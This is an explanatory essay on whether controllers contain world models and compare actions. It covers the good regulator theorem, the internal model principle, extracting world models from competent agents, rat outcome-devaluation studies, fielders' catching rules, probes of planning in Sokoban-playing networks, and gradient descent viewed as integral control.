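In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth, who also works on agent foundations, called the title and abstract of Conant and Ashby's paper "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" on a piece of mathematics. He points out that people usually build a model by reconstructing a system's variables from partial information. In Conant and Ashby's proof, the regulator receives the system's state directly, and one that just copied the state to its output would count as having a model. The theorem still works if the regulator gets only indirect data from which the state can be deduced. It then shows that the regulator behaves the same as one that first works out the state and then acts on it, though the regulator itself may not work this way.

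Wentworth gives four conditions under which it must. The regulator makes optimal decisions. Its information arrives in two instalments, so it has to store something from the first until the second comes. Storage is costly, so it keeps as little as it can. And the second instalment can set many different tasks, enough that any two different conclusions from the early data call for different actions in at least one task. The stored information then has to match the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probability of each state of the system given the early data. (*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the original result in another direction, to outcomes that are partly random.)

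This is a much more substantial model, mainly because of the fourth condition, since a regulator with only one task can discard whatever that task doesn't need. The stored information is still about the state of the system. It covers the results of actions only if the state is defined to include them, for example by including the rate at which the house loses heat, and if some task depends on them.

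### An integrator and a steady push

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the internal model principle for linear systems in 1976. Under this principle, a controller must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance and the reference if it works from the error, keeps the loop stable, and still brings the error to zero after small changes in the plant.

The scalar plant shows what such a copy looks like. Add a steady push $d$, so that $\dot x = x + u + d$. Under the law $u = -3x$, the error settles at half of $d$ and stays there. To remove the rest, the controller needs an integrator, a running total $z$ of the error:

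$$\dot z = x, \qquad u = -3x - z.$$

The total stops changing only when $x$ is zero, and the plant then stays at rest only if $z = d$. If a push of 1 begins when both $x$ and $z$ are zero, the error rises to about 0.37 after one unit of time and then fades, while $z$ climbs to 1. A constant push obeys the equation $\dot d = 0$. When the error is zero, the integrator obeys $\dot z = 0$, and this is the copy that the principle demands. (A push that came and went once a minute would call for an oscillator with a period of a minute.)

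The integrator cancels the push without comparing any actions, and its final value contains less information about the untaken ones than it appears to. In the example, $z$ equals the push, so an analyst who knows the plant can work out that $x$ would drift at a rate of 1 if the controller went idle. But suppose a weak motor delivers only 80% of each command. The loop still removes the error, and $z$ settles at 1.25. It would also settle at 1.25 with a sound motor and a push of 1.25. If the controller went idle, $x$ would start to drift at a rate of 1 with the weak motor and at 1.25 with the sound one. The final value of $z$ therefore does not determine the drift, because it records only the command that cancels the push.

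The general theory has the same gap. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) restates an abstract version of the principle that does not need linear systems. One system models another if there is a map between their states that discards detail but respects the dynamics, so that letting the original system take a step and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying first and then letting the model take a step. The principle guarantees that the controller models the environment, which produces the disturbances and which neither the controller nor the plant can influence.

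Baltieri and colleagues also prove that such a model can be interpreted as Bayesian filtering, the updating of beliefs about a hidden state as observations come in. This filtering is odd because each belief determines the next, whatever the observation. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, goes further, arguing that the good regulator theorem and the internal model principle both define "internal model" so loosely that systems without one qualify.

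### Beliefs assigned from outside

Researchers in artificial life have built many machines that perform tasks with no apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, set out to prove a theorem that covers these machines too. They call some joint states of an agent and its environment good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of good states that the pair never leaves once inside.

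A toy thermostat meets this definition. It is either on, with the furnace burning, or off. The room's temperature is always a whole number of degrees, and it rises by one degree each hour the thermostat is on and falls by one each hour it is off. The thermostat turns off when it reads 66°F, turns on when it reads 64°F, and stays as it is at 65°F. If it starts on at 64°F, the thermostat and room move to on at 65°F, off at 66°F, off at 65°F, and then back to on at 64°F.

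An observer can now assign beliefs to the thermostat. When it is on, it "believes" that the room is at 64 or 65°F, and when it is off, that the room is at 65 or 66°F. These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. For example, an hour of heating takes a room at 64 or 65°F to 65 or 66°F. If the reading is then 66°F, the thermostat turns off, and 66°F is one of the temperatures assigned to "off". The new belief includes 65°F again, even though the reading ruled it out, but the definition allows this loss of information. Virgo and colleagues prove that every good regulator can be interpreted in this way, as also believing that its goal is met.

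They stress that the observer chooses the goal and the interpretation, and that the model may be trivial. Under their theorem, even a doorstop has a model, because it holds a door open. It has only one state, so its beliefs never change. At the other extreme, a detective who rules out suspects one by one has beliefs that depend on each clue.

Actions that a controller never takes do not constrain its beliefs. The model that the observer assigns to the toy thermostat covers the whole environment, including what would happen if the furnace were off at 64°F. But the furnace is never off at 64°F in the thermostat's cycle, and the test for consistent beliefs uses only actions the thermostat takes. The thermostat would have the same beliefs even if leaving the furnace off for an hour at 64°F would freeze the pipes.

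### Agents that can pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind show how to recover the missing information from agents that can do far more than a thermostat. They define a world model as an estimate of the probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ with which each action leads from one state to another. The formula for action values uses these probabilities, so an analyst who had them could rank every action for any cost function.

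The environment in the theorem has finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that do not change over time. The agent can get from any state to any other and sees the state in full. It chooses each action deterministically, based on its goal and the history so far. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as eventually reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher at the next step, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

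The main assumption is that the agent is competent, meaning that for every goal up to some depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best chance any agent could have. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works inside or how it learned.

Suppose an analyst wants to know how often a robot's push opens a sticky door. The analyst tells the robot to push the door ten times, returning to the closed door each time, and lets it choose between two goals. If the robot turns left first, the door must open at most $k$ times, and if it turns right first, more than $k$ times. The first move commits the robot to one goal, so it shows which goal the robot treats as more likely to succeed.

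If a push opens the door 30% of the time, the chance of at most two openings in ten is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. A perfect robot therefore turns right when $k$ is 2 and left when $k$ is 3. The analyst raises $k$ from zero and notes where the robot switches, which gives the median number of openings, 3 in 10, and so an estimated probability of 0.3. The analyst needs to see only the first move for each goal and never has to see a push.

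An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, but its competence limits how far off it can be. With $\delta = 0.5$, the robot could turn left when $k$ is 2, because a 38% chance is more than half of the 62% chance on the other branch. It couldn't turn left when $k$ is 1, because 15% is less than half of 85%. By the same reasoning, it must turn left by the time $k$ is 4. The estimate therefore lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

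Repeating this for every state, action and result yields a whole world model, $\hat P$. For goals up to depth $n$, its errors satisfy

$$\left|\hat P(s'\mid s,a) - P(s'\mid s,a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where $P$ on the right is the true probability. Each attempt adds two subgoals, getting to the right place to act and then getting the right result, and the first move adds one. A depth of 51 therefore allows 25 attempts. For an agent that never does worse than the best possible ($\delta = 0$) and a true probability of 0.5, the error is at most $\sqrt{0.5/50} = 0.1$. (The bound is generous here. Such an agent would switch at 12 or 13 out of 25, which puts the estimate within 0.02.) With $\delta = 0.5$ the bound rises to 0.14, but greater depth can make up for that: at depth 5,001 it is 0.014.

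Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, this method starts from a known goal and infers how the world works. It avoids the ambiguity of inferring a reward because the analyst can set as many goals as needed and observe how the controller's choice changes.

The goals also have to extend beyond the next step. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve immediately after its first action, its choices put no limit on any transition probability. If it picks action $a$ when the goal is to land in a certain state next, the analyst learns only that $a$ is at least as likely to get there as any other action. The chances could be 90% and 10%, or both could be 1%. Such an agent can act optimally by knowing which action is best for each goal, without representing how likely any action is to achieve it.

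Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results in a given state. They gave agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount, and recovered world models with a simplified version of the procedure. The average errors in the recovered probabilities include these:

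| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some of the goals, so none met the theorem's assumption of competence at all of them. The method still worked, and its average error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the depth of goals that an agent could handle at low average regret. Increasing the depth from 50 to 600 reduced the error only slightly. The remaining error presumably comes from the agent itself, since 500 steps allow only about five tries of each action in each state.

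These agents also had a world model by construction, since each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them. The extraction procedure used only the agents' choices, so the experiment is good evidence that the procedure works when the assumption of competence fails. The experiment does not show what the procedure would find in an agent that learned without an explicit model.

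### Random choices and hidden states

Real agents often randomise, and few see the whole state of the world. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, allows for both and requires only that average regret be low. Regret is the fraction by which an agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible.

Each either-or goal amounts to a bet. Suppose the better bet wins three times in four and the worse one once in four. An agent that picks the worse bet with probability $w$ wins with probability $0.75 - 0.5w$, so its regret is $\tfrac23 w$. If its average regret on such bets is 0.05, it picks the worse one 7.5% of the time. Regret is a poor measure of how often the agent picks the worse of two nearly even bets, because doing so barely lowers its chance of winning. An agent that randomises may not switch bets at a single value of $k$, so Nayebi adds up its probabilities of betting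 on "more than $k$" over all values of $k$, and bounds the average error of the resulting world model.

Hidden states are harder because two environments with different inner workings can produce the same observations for every sequence of actions, and an agent can do well in either without knowing which it is in. Nayebi therefore looks for predictions of observations, such as the chance that a given sequence of actions will lead to a given observation. The agent bets on the prediction, and the environment then carries out the actions.

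A plain bet on whether an event will happen reveals only whether the event is more likely than not. Nayebi proves that even a perfect bettor's choices do not determine the exact probabilities. An observer can recover them if the agent instead chooses between the bet and a lottery with known odds, over a range of odds. With $K$ evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of $\bar\delta$, the mean squared error is at most $2\bar\delta + 1/(4K^2)$. For ten lotteries, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most 0.05 with no regret and at most 0.15 with an average regret of 0.01.

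To keep its regret low, an agent must also remember things. A thermometer may read 65°F both in a house whose radiators are still hot and in one whose radiators have gone cold. Suppose that with the furnace off, the first house will probably be warmer in ten minutes and the second probably won't. An agent that remembers only the reading has to bet the same way on both. If the right bet wins three times in four in each house, the agent's average regret across the two houses is at least one third, however it bets.

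Winning such bets is close to stating a forecast, so it is not very surprising that an agent that wins them has the forecasts. Richens and colleagues' either-or goals are somewhat similar, though their agent must also carry out the branch it chooses. In both cases the theorems apply to agents that face questions about what various actions would lead to and answer them well.

### Tendencies and particular cases

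Even a perfect world model of this sort leaves out some facts about untaken actions. Nayebi proves this with two small worlds, each of which we can picture as a lamp with a button. At each step, a hidden fair coin is flipped. In the first world, the lamp lights if the coin shows heads, and the button does nothing. In the second, pressing the button makes the lamp light on tails instead. If $U = 1$ means heads, $A = 1$ means pressing the button and $\oplus$ means "one or the other but not both", the lamp's next state is $U$ in the first world and $A \oplus U$ in the second.

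In both worlds, the lamp lights half the time whether or not the agent presses the button, so the agent cannot tell the worlds apart by pressing and watching. But the worlds differ in what would have happened on a given occasion if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the agent did not press the button and the lamp lit, so the coin must have shown heads. If the agent had pressed the button, the lamp would still have lit in the first world but would have stayed dark in the second.

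The computer scientist Judea Pearl places interventions and counterfactuals on different levels of causal knowledge. Interventions concern what an action tends to bring about, while counterfactuals concern what would have happened this time under a different action, given what did happen. The distinction disappears if nothing is random, because the state and the action then determine the result.

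Ranking actions by their expected results requires only the tendencies, because the formula for action values contains $P(s'\mid s,a)$ and no term relating one action's result to another's. If a lit lamp is worth 1 and a dark one 0, pressing and not pressing are each worth a half in both worlds. A controller could therefore rank actions without knowing what would have happened on any particular occasion had it acted differently. Scoring the thermostat against a default of "furnace off" likewise requires only the probabilities of the temperatures under that default. To tell whether the furnace made the difference this morning, one would need to know what the temperature would have been without it.

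### One dial

A thermostat's dial lets it take a limited range of goals, so an analyst can try Richens and colleagues' method on it. With the room at 63°F and the furnace off, the analyst turns the dial up from 55°F until the furnace comes on. This happens at a setting of about 63°F, or slightly higher, in any house. The analyst therefore learns the thermometer's reading, but not how an hour with the furnace on or off would change the room's temperature.

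The thermostat would behave the same way in these tests if the house cooled to 58°F in an idle hour. An analyst therefore cannot work out the forecast of 61°F, or the cost of 20 that depends on it, from the thermostat alone, and has to study the house.

Suppose a more capable device could bring the room to any temperature at any hour, burning as little fuel as possible, without a practice run. It would have to start the furnace earlier in a draughty house than in a snug one. An analyst could work out how fast the house warms by asking for 65°F at various hours and noting when the furnace came on. The analyst could get forecasts from this device, even with the same thermometer and furnace, because it would have to do more jobs well.

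Even such a device could contain the information without comparing any actions. Richens and colleagues say they prove that an agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning. A lookup table with the best action for every goal and history up to some depth would meet every assumption of their theorem. An analyst could extract the transition probabilities from the table, even though whoever filled it in had done all the ranking beforehand. Studies of the insides of trained networks provide separate evidence that some of them plan, but the theorem would hold even if none did.

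## How to tell whether a controller compares actions before acting

The reduction of mechanism requires that the controller itself rank possible actions, and good choices alone can't show whether it does. Two very small controllers illustrate what evidence could settle the question.

### A search and a stored rule

Both controllers read an error $x$ and output a correction $u$ between −1 and 1. One of them is a search. It tries finely spaced values of $u$ across that range, gives each the cost $(x+u)^2 + u^2$, and outputs the value with the lowest cost. The other applies a stored rule, "$-x/2$, clipped to ±1". When $x = 1.2$, the search computes these costs among others:

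| Correction $u$ | −1 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1.04 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 1.44 |

The controller that compares actions outputs −0.6, and so does the rule. They also agree at every other error, because the cost is lowest at $u = -x/2$ and rises steadily on either side, so if that value is out of range, the nearest end of the range is best. Varying $x$ therefore can't distinguish them. Showing that the behaviour fits a cost function doesn't help either, since some cost function fits any controller.

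Now tighten the limit to 0.5. The search tries only values between −0.5 and 0.5, and outputs −0.5. The stored rule still outputs −0.6. (An observer would have to read the command to see this. If the limit is a mechanical stop, the motor halts at 0.5 under either controller.)

With two motors, the difference can also show up in the motion. Suppose the cost is $(x+u_1+u_2)^2 + u_1^2 + u_2^2$, which at $x = 1.2$ is lowest when each motor contributes −0.4. If a mechanical stop limits the first motor to −0.2, a search that takes the stop into account sends −0.5 to the second motor to make up part of the shortfall, while a rule that stores the old answer leaves the second motor at −0.4.

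Changing the goal works the same way. If the weight on effort triples, the cost becomes $(x+u)^2 + 3u^2$ and the best correction at $x = 1.2$ is −0.3. Given the new cost, the search outputs −0.3 on its next try because it uses the cost to compute its answer. The rule still outputs −0.6 because it contains only the answer to the old problem. Changing a goal or constraint is therefore a useful test.

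The test is not decisive, because a controller can pass it without comparing actions. Turning a thermostat's dial from 65°F to 60°F changes the goal, and the thermostat responds correctly at once because its rule has an input for the setting. An engineer could give the stored rule more inputs too. If $w$ is the weight on effort, the formula $u = -x/(1+w)$, clipped to the current limit, passes both of the one-motor tests above without evaluating any alternatives.

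Passing the test therefore shows that the goal or constraint affects the action at the time of acting. Passing is better evidence for a search if no designer would have provided an input for the change. Failing the test is not decisive either, because a search whose range had not been updated to the new limit would keep trying values down to −1 and output −0.6.

Inspecting and altering a controller's internal states gives a more direct test. When $x = 1.2$, the search must hold the cost of −0.5, which is 0.74, until it has compared it with another cost. If an engineer overwrote that number with 0.70, the search would output −0.5, whereas the stored rule has no such number to overwrite. Good evidence that a controller compares actions internally would therefore be a state inside it that tracks how good an untaken action would be, and that changes the choice when altered.

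### Watt's governor

James Watt's centrifugal governor kept steam engines running at a constant speed. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle, and two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends hang from the spindle. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. At a steady speed, the angle $\theta$ of the arms from the vertical satisfies

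$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{l\,\Omega^2},$$

where $g$ is gravity, $l$ is the length of the arms and $\Omega$ is the spindle's speed in radians per second. For half-metre arms, taking gravity as 10, the angle is about 37° at a speed of 5 and 56° at a speed of 6.

In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder used Watt's governor to argue that intelligent behaviour might not need computation. He contrasted it with an imaginary computational one that follows a list of steps. It measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates what the pressure should be and how far to move the valve, moves it, and starts again. In Watt's governor, the arms, the valve and the engine all change smoothly and at the same time, without separate steps.

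Van Gelder also denied that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. He observed that the usual explanations of the governor never mention representation, and that the angle lags behind the speed whenever the speed is changing, so the two don't correlate properly. His deepest objection was that the angle and the speed each determine the other at every moment, and he thought representation was too simple a concept to describe that relationship.

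William Bechtel rejected each of these arguments in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998). He argued that a state represents something if it carries information about that thing for another process that relies on the information. The valve linkage cannot respond to the flywheel's speed directly, so Watt added the arms to turn the speed into an angle, which the linkage can use. The lag only makes the angle a little wrong at times, and representations can be wrong. In an extreme case that Bechtel borrowed from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, a radiation alarm still represents leaks even if it has only ever given false alarms. He also saw no reason why a state could not represent something that it goes on to change.

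Bechtel argues convincingly that the angle of the arms represents the engine's current speed. Lifting the arms by hand would close the valve even if the engine were running slowly, so the valve depends on the angle as its only sign of the speed. A governor that searched over valve positions would also need states that represented the speeds other positions would lead to, and a part that compared those speeds. The governor has only one angle at a time, which the linkage turns into one valve position. As the arms rise from 37° to 56°, they pass through every angle in between, but the valve moves with them and the engine receives steam at each setting, so the governor takes each of these actions without first comparing it with others.

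A controller can represent and compute without comparing two actions. On van Gelder's account, the governor doesn't search because it doesn't compute at all. Bechtel argues that it has a representation, but even then it doesn't search. The imaginary computational governor doesn't search either, because it calculates a single adjustment and makes it.

### Rats and spoiled food

Psychologists can't inspect a rat's brain the way an engineer inspects a governor, so they have relied mostly on changing the rat's goal. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the standard design, called outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Separately, the experimenter gives it pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill, until it develops an aversion to the pellets. A control group receives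 the same pellets and injections, but on different days. Both groups then get the lever back, but pressing it no longer produces pellets.

Withholding pellets during the test is important because a rat that received them could learn from scratch that pressing now brings something nasty. Without pellets, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that the lever produces pellets and that pellets are now bad. Psychologists call the pressing goal-directed if it decreases, and a habit if it continues even though the rat would refuse to eat the pellets.

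In the usual training, where the lever is available for half an hour or more at a time, about 360 rewarded presses can produce a habit. Bouton's group instead sounded a 30-second tone and rewarded presses only while it was on, at random intervals that averaged 30 seconds. After 4, 22 or 66 sessions, rats still pressed less once the pellets had made them ill. The rats trained for 66 sessions had made about 1,054 rewarded presses, nearly three times as many as had produced habits in the usual training.

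On that schedule, only about half the tones brought a pellet. When the group made sure every tone brought at least one, the rats did form a habit, although the total number of rewarded presses was the same. Bouton's explanation is that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once a cue reliably predicts the reward. But when the cue was a lever that slid into the cage, rats formed habits whether or not every trial brought a reward.

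Other results suggest that the amount of practice is an even poorer guide. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a review of this research, notes that in many studies extensive training produced no habit at all. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* found that rats were insensitive to devaluation after 2 and 8 sessions, sensitive after 16, and insensitive again after 31. The rats with 31 sessions reliably preferred the lever they knew to an unfamiliar one, which helped to distinguish their insensitivity from that seen after 2 and 8 sessions. A gentler way to devalue a reward is to let the animal eat its fill of it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed less after 45 minutes with the flavour they had been working for than after 45 minutes with a different one.

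These experiments show convincingly that some lever pressing depends on what the animal currently thinks of the food, but they don't establish whether the animal compares actions. A rat could have a stored link from the lever to the pellet and press whenever it likes the pellet. That rat would pass the test after considering only one action.

Failing the test doesn't rule out comparison either. Many neuroscientists explain habits with a form of reinforcement learning in which the brain stores a long-run value for each action and updates it only through experience. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) describes the brain as then selecting among these stored values. A rat that worked this way would compare its options every time it pressed the lever, but it would use an outdated value for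 the pellet. On the older theory, the cage simply triggers the press and the rat compares nothing. Both theories predict that the rat keeps pressing.

Russek and colleagues also show how a system can pass a devaluation test without working through the consequences of its actions when it chooses. It stores a prediction of how often each future situation will follow from the present one, with later visits counting for less. If $T$ contains the probabilities of moving between situations and $r$ the reward in each, the values are

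$$V = (I + \gamma T + \gamma^2T^2 + \dots)\,r = Mr.$$

The matrix $M$ is called the successor representation. As *Reward Bases* explains, a system that stores $M$ can compute the right values immediately after any change in $r$.

Suppose a rat must choose between two doors. The left door opens onto a passage to cheese, worth 10, and the right door onto a passage to sugar water, worth 6. Each food is two steps away, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the doors are worth 8.1 and 4.86. If the cheese makes the rat ill and its worth falls to zero, multiplying the new food values by the stored $M$ gives 0 and 4.86. The rat then goes right without having to simulate the routes through the maze.

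But suppose the cheese is still good and the experimenter swaps what the passages lead to. The rat learns this by being placed in each passage, without going through the doors. Its stored prediction is still that the left door leads to cheese, so it goes left and finds sugar water. To choose correctly, it would have to combine what it knew about the doors with what it has just learned about the passages.

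*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a version of this test for people. Participants see two sequences of three images, each ending in a different reward. They then see the sequences again, starting from the second image, with either the rewards or the third images swapped. Finally, they choose between the two first images. Someone who relies on a stored $M$ should choose correctly after the rewards are swapped, but not after the images are swapped.

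Success on the harder version would not show when the thinking took place. Russek and colleagues propose two improved systems that can adjust to a blocked or changed route. One updates its stored predictions at the moment of choice, and the other updates them beforehand, by replaying past experience while idle. A rat using the second system could update its predictions overnight and look up the result in the morning. A test that records only the choice would give the same result for both systems.

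Studies of brain damage provide some evidence from inside the controller. Russek and colleagues report that rodents with damage to the dorsomedial part of the striatum no longer adjust when a reward loses its value. Rodents with damage to the neighbouring dorsolateral part keep adjusting even after long training that would normally produce a habit. The two kinds of behaviour therefore depend on different tissue. However, the two regions belong to circuits with much the same structure, and Russek and colleagues suggest they may perform similar computations on different inputs. Destroying a region is also a much less precise intervention than changing 0.74 to 0.70, and it doesn't show whether the region compared actions, predicted the food or did something that both depend on.

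### Running for a ball

A fielder's path to a high ball looks like the result of a prediction. *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (Belousov, Neumann and colleagues, 2016) starts from two theories of how people catch such a ball. One is that they predict the ball's trajectory and plan where to run, and the other is that they follow a simple rule that turns what they see at each moment into a movement.

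The physicist Seville Chapman described such a rule in 1968. Suppose a ball is flying straight toward the fielder with horizontal speed $v$ and will land after a time $T$. Ignoring air resistance, its height at time $t$ is $\tfrac12 g\,t(T-t)$. For a fielder who is already standing at the landing point, the ball's horizontal distance is $v(T-t)$, so the angle $\alpha$ at which the fielder looks up satisfies

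$$\tan\alpha = \frac{\tfrac12 g\,t(T-t)}{v(T-t)} = \frac{g}{2v}\,t.$$

The tangent rises at a constant rate. From anywhere else on the line of flight, it doesn't. Take a ball that travels at 10 metres per second horizontally and lands 40 metres away after four seconds:

| Fielder stands at | $\tan\alpha$ after 1 s | after 2 s | after 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 m (too close) | 0.58 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
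| 40 m | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 50 m (too far back) | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

A fielder can therefore back up when the tangent speeds up and run in when it slows down, without working out where the ball will land. In an experiment reported in 1996, the psychologists Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes filmed skilled fielders running for balls from a machine 45 metres away. The fielders ran at speeds that kept the acceleration of the tangent close to zero. They reached the right place just as the ball did, whereas someone who knew the landing point could have run there early and waited.

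Belousov and colleagues showed that a planner might run the same way as a catcher following the rule. They modelled catching as a decision problem in which the catcher sees the ball imperfectly, and solved it with optimal control theory. The four main catching rules in the literature came out as optimal solutions when the catcher had enough time to keep the ball in view. With different amounts of noise, delay and flight time, the best policy became more predictive. They describe the result as a unifying explanation of the two theories.

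It unifies them as descriptions of behaviour. The optimisation ran on the researchers' computer, and the result is compatible with a fielder who plans each run, one who learned the rule through years of practice, and one who was born with something like it.

The path a pursuer takes is similarly poor evidence of whether it compares actions. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026) derives the exact best policy for pursuing a target that moves in a straight line at constant speed. If distance from the target along the way isn't penalized and later rewards count in full, the best policy is dominated by prediction, and the pursuer heads for where the target will be. If distance is penalized, the best policy shifts toward chasing the target's current position. A pursuer that always runs straight at its target might therefore be planning well under a penalty that makes chasing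 sensible.

Hiding the ball halfway through its flight would be a better test, because a rule that depends on seeing the ball would then have no input. A fielder who still ran to the right place would have to be using a prediction. But that prediction could be about the ball alone, which follows the same path wherever the fielder runs. To compare different ways of running, the fielder would also have to predict the result of each.

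### Inside a network that plays Sokoban

Researchers can read and alter every number in an artificial neural network, which makes the more direct test possible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used this access in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* to study a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled 8-by-8 grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

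The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It has a memory laid out like the board and runs three rounds of internal computation before each move. Bush and colleagues trained it on 250 million moves, without giving it a world model or a search procedure. Earlier researchers had found that DRC networks solve more puzzles if they have to wait a few moves before starting. This suggests planning but doesn't establish it, because extra time helps any computation that improves its answer step by step. For example, a calculator can find the square root of 2 by starting from 1 and correcting that to 1.5 and then to 1.417, without comparing alternative answers.

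Bush and colleagues counted the network as planning if it formed sequences of future actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on the result. They first looked for two kinds of information about each square of the board: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never".

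Bush and colleagues looked for this information with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. They trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000. Probes given the network's memory did far better than probes given only the board. A probe with just 160 adjustable numbers, given only the part of the memory that corresponded to the square in question, was usually enough, and such a small probe would have had trouble solving the puzzle by itself.

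Combined across the whole board, the probes' answers usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues could watch these routes grow, some forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several could grow at once. In some examples, an obvious route appeared first, then a longer one replaced it because the obvious route would not work. When the network had to wait for five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the routes predicted its later moves increasingly well.

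These observations alone would not show that the routes affect the moves, so Bush and colleagues changed them. They designed puzzles with a short and a long way to reach the same result, where the network normally takes the short one. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the memory at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded if the network then solved the puzzle the long way. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar strength. They tried this on 200 puzzles of each type, in each of the network's three layers:

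| What took the longer route | Pattern added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player | From trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The player | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box | From trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random patterns worked surprisingly often in some cases, and their success varied widely between patterns. But the gap is still large for the player in every layer and for boxes in the third layer, so the network's moves clearly depend on the routes in its memory. Bush and colleagues also examined the network after every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training, and found that versions with clearer routes in memory benefited more from extra time.

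This is much stronger evidence of planning than any rat's lever press could provide, but it is less complete as evidence that the network compares routes. The intervention erased one route and wrote in the beginning of another, so its success doesn't show that the network had already ranked the long route second. The evidence that the network evaluates routes comes mainly from examples in which it abandoned one for another, which Bush and colleagues call suggestive. A network that had only one route at a time and kept repairing it would produce similar pictures.

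Later in 2025, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues came closer to a direct answer in *Interpreting learned search*, which partly reverse-engineers a DRC network that plays Sokoban. They found activity for particular squares and directions whose strength works like a score. It determines which branch of a plan survives when branches compete, and when the network backs out of a dead end. This strength is something like the 0.74 in the small search, a number attached to a course of action that the network may go on to reject. The network differs from a textbook search in other ways, such as handling each box separately instead of representing whole future boards.

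Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second type of network that plays Sokoban, and in a DRC network that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether networks in general learn to plan. Looking ahead is unusually useful in Sokoban because mistakes may only become apparent many moves later. A network that has learned to balance a broom might not plan at all.

Looking inside a network also requires some idea of what to look for. Bush and colleagues chose their two kinds of information because Sokoban takes place on a grid where each push affects only nearby squares. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises a related worry about work by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers to recognise goal-directed networks from their internal activity. Their examples of goal-directed networks were ones that had learned from sparse rewards, so the classifiers' accuracy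 depends on whether sparse rewards produce goals.

An intervention that changes behaviour partly answers this worry, because it shows that the network uses the information, whatever the researcher calls it. A probe that finds nothing is harder to interpret, since the network might compare its options in a form the probe cannot read. To rule out comparison, we need to account for every part that produces the action. Nobody yet has a complete account of this kind for a trained network, but for Watt's governor it only has to cover a spindle, two arms, a linkage and a valve.

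## Optimisation algorithms as feedback loops

The opposite claim, that every search is a kind of control, is easiest to defend for gradient descent, a method for finding the lowest point of a function. It starts from some candidate, calculates the slope there, takes a step downhill in proportion to the slope, and repeats. It counts as a search because it generates one candidate after another and usually ends with a good one. Its update rule also resembles those used in feedback control.

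### Gradient descent as integral control

Take $f(x) = (x-4)^2$, which is lowest at $x = 4$. Its slope, or gradient, is $2(x-4)$, so with a step size of $\alpha$ the method is

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \alpha \cdot 2(x_k - 4).$$

In control terms, the current candidate $x_k$ is the state and the gradient is the measured error, which is zero at the target and has opposite signs on either side. Each update subtracts the latest gradient times a fixed constant $\alpha$, so the candidate is always the starting point minus $\alpha$ times the sum of all the gradients so far. The update is therefore an integrator, like the running total that cancelled a steady push on the scalar plant.

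Subtracting 4 from both sides gives the error $e_k = x_k - 4$ after each step:

$$e_{k+1} = (1 - 2\alpha)\,e_k.$$

With a step size of 0.4, each step multiplies the error by 0.2, so the error falls from 4 to 0.8 to 0.16. Increasing the step size to 1.1 changes the multiplier to −1.2, so each candidate lands on the opposite side of the target from the last, and further away.

| Step size | Error multiplier | Candidates, starting from 0 |
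|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.2, 3.84, 3.968 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4, 4, 4 |
| 1 | −1 | 8, 0, 8 |
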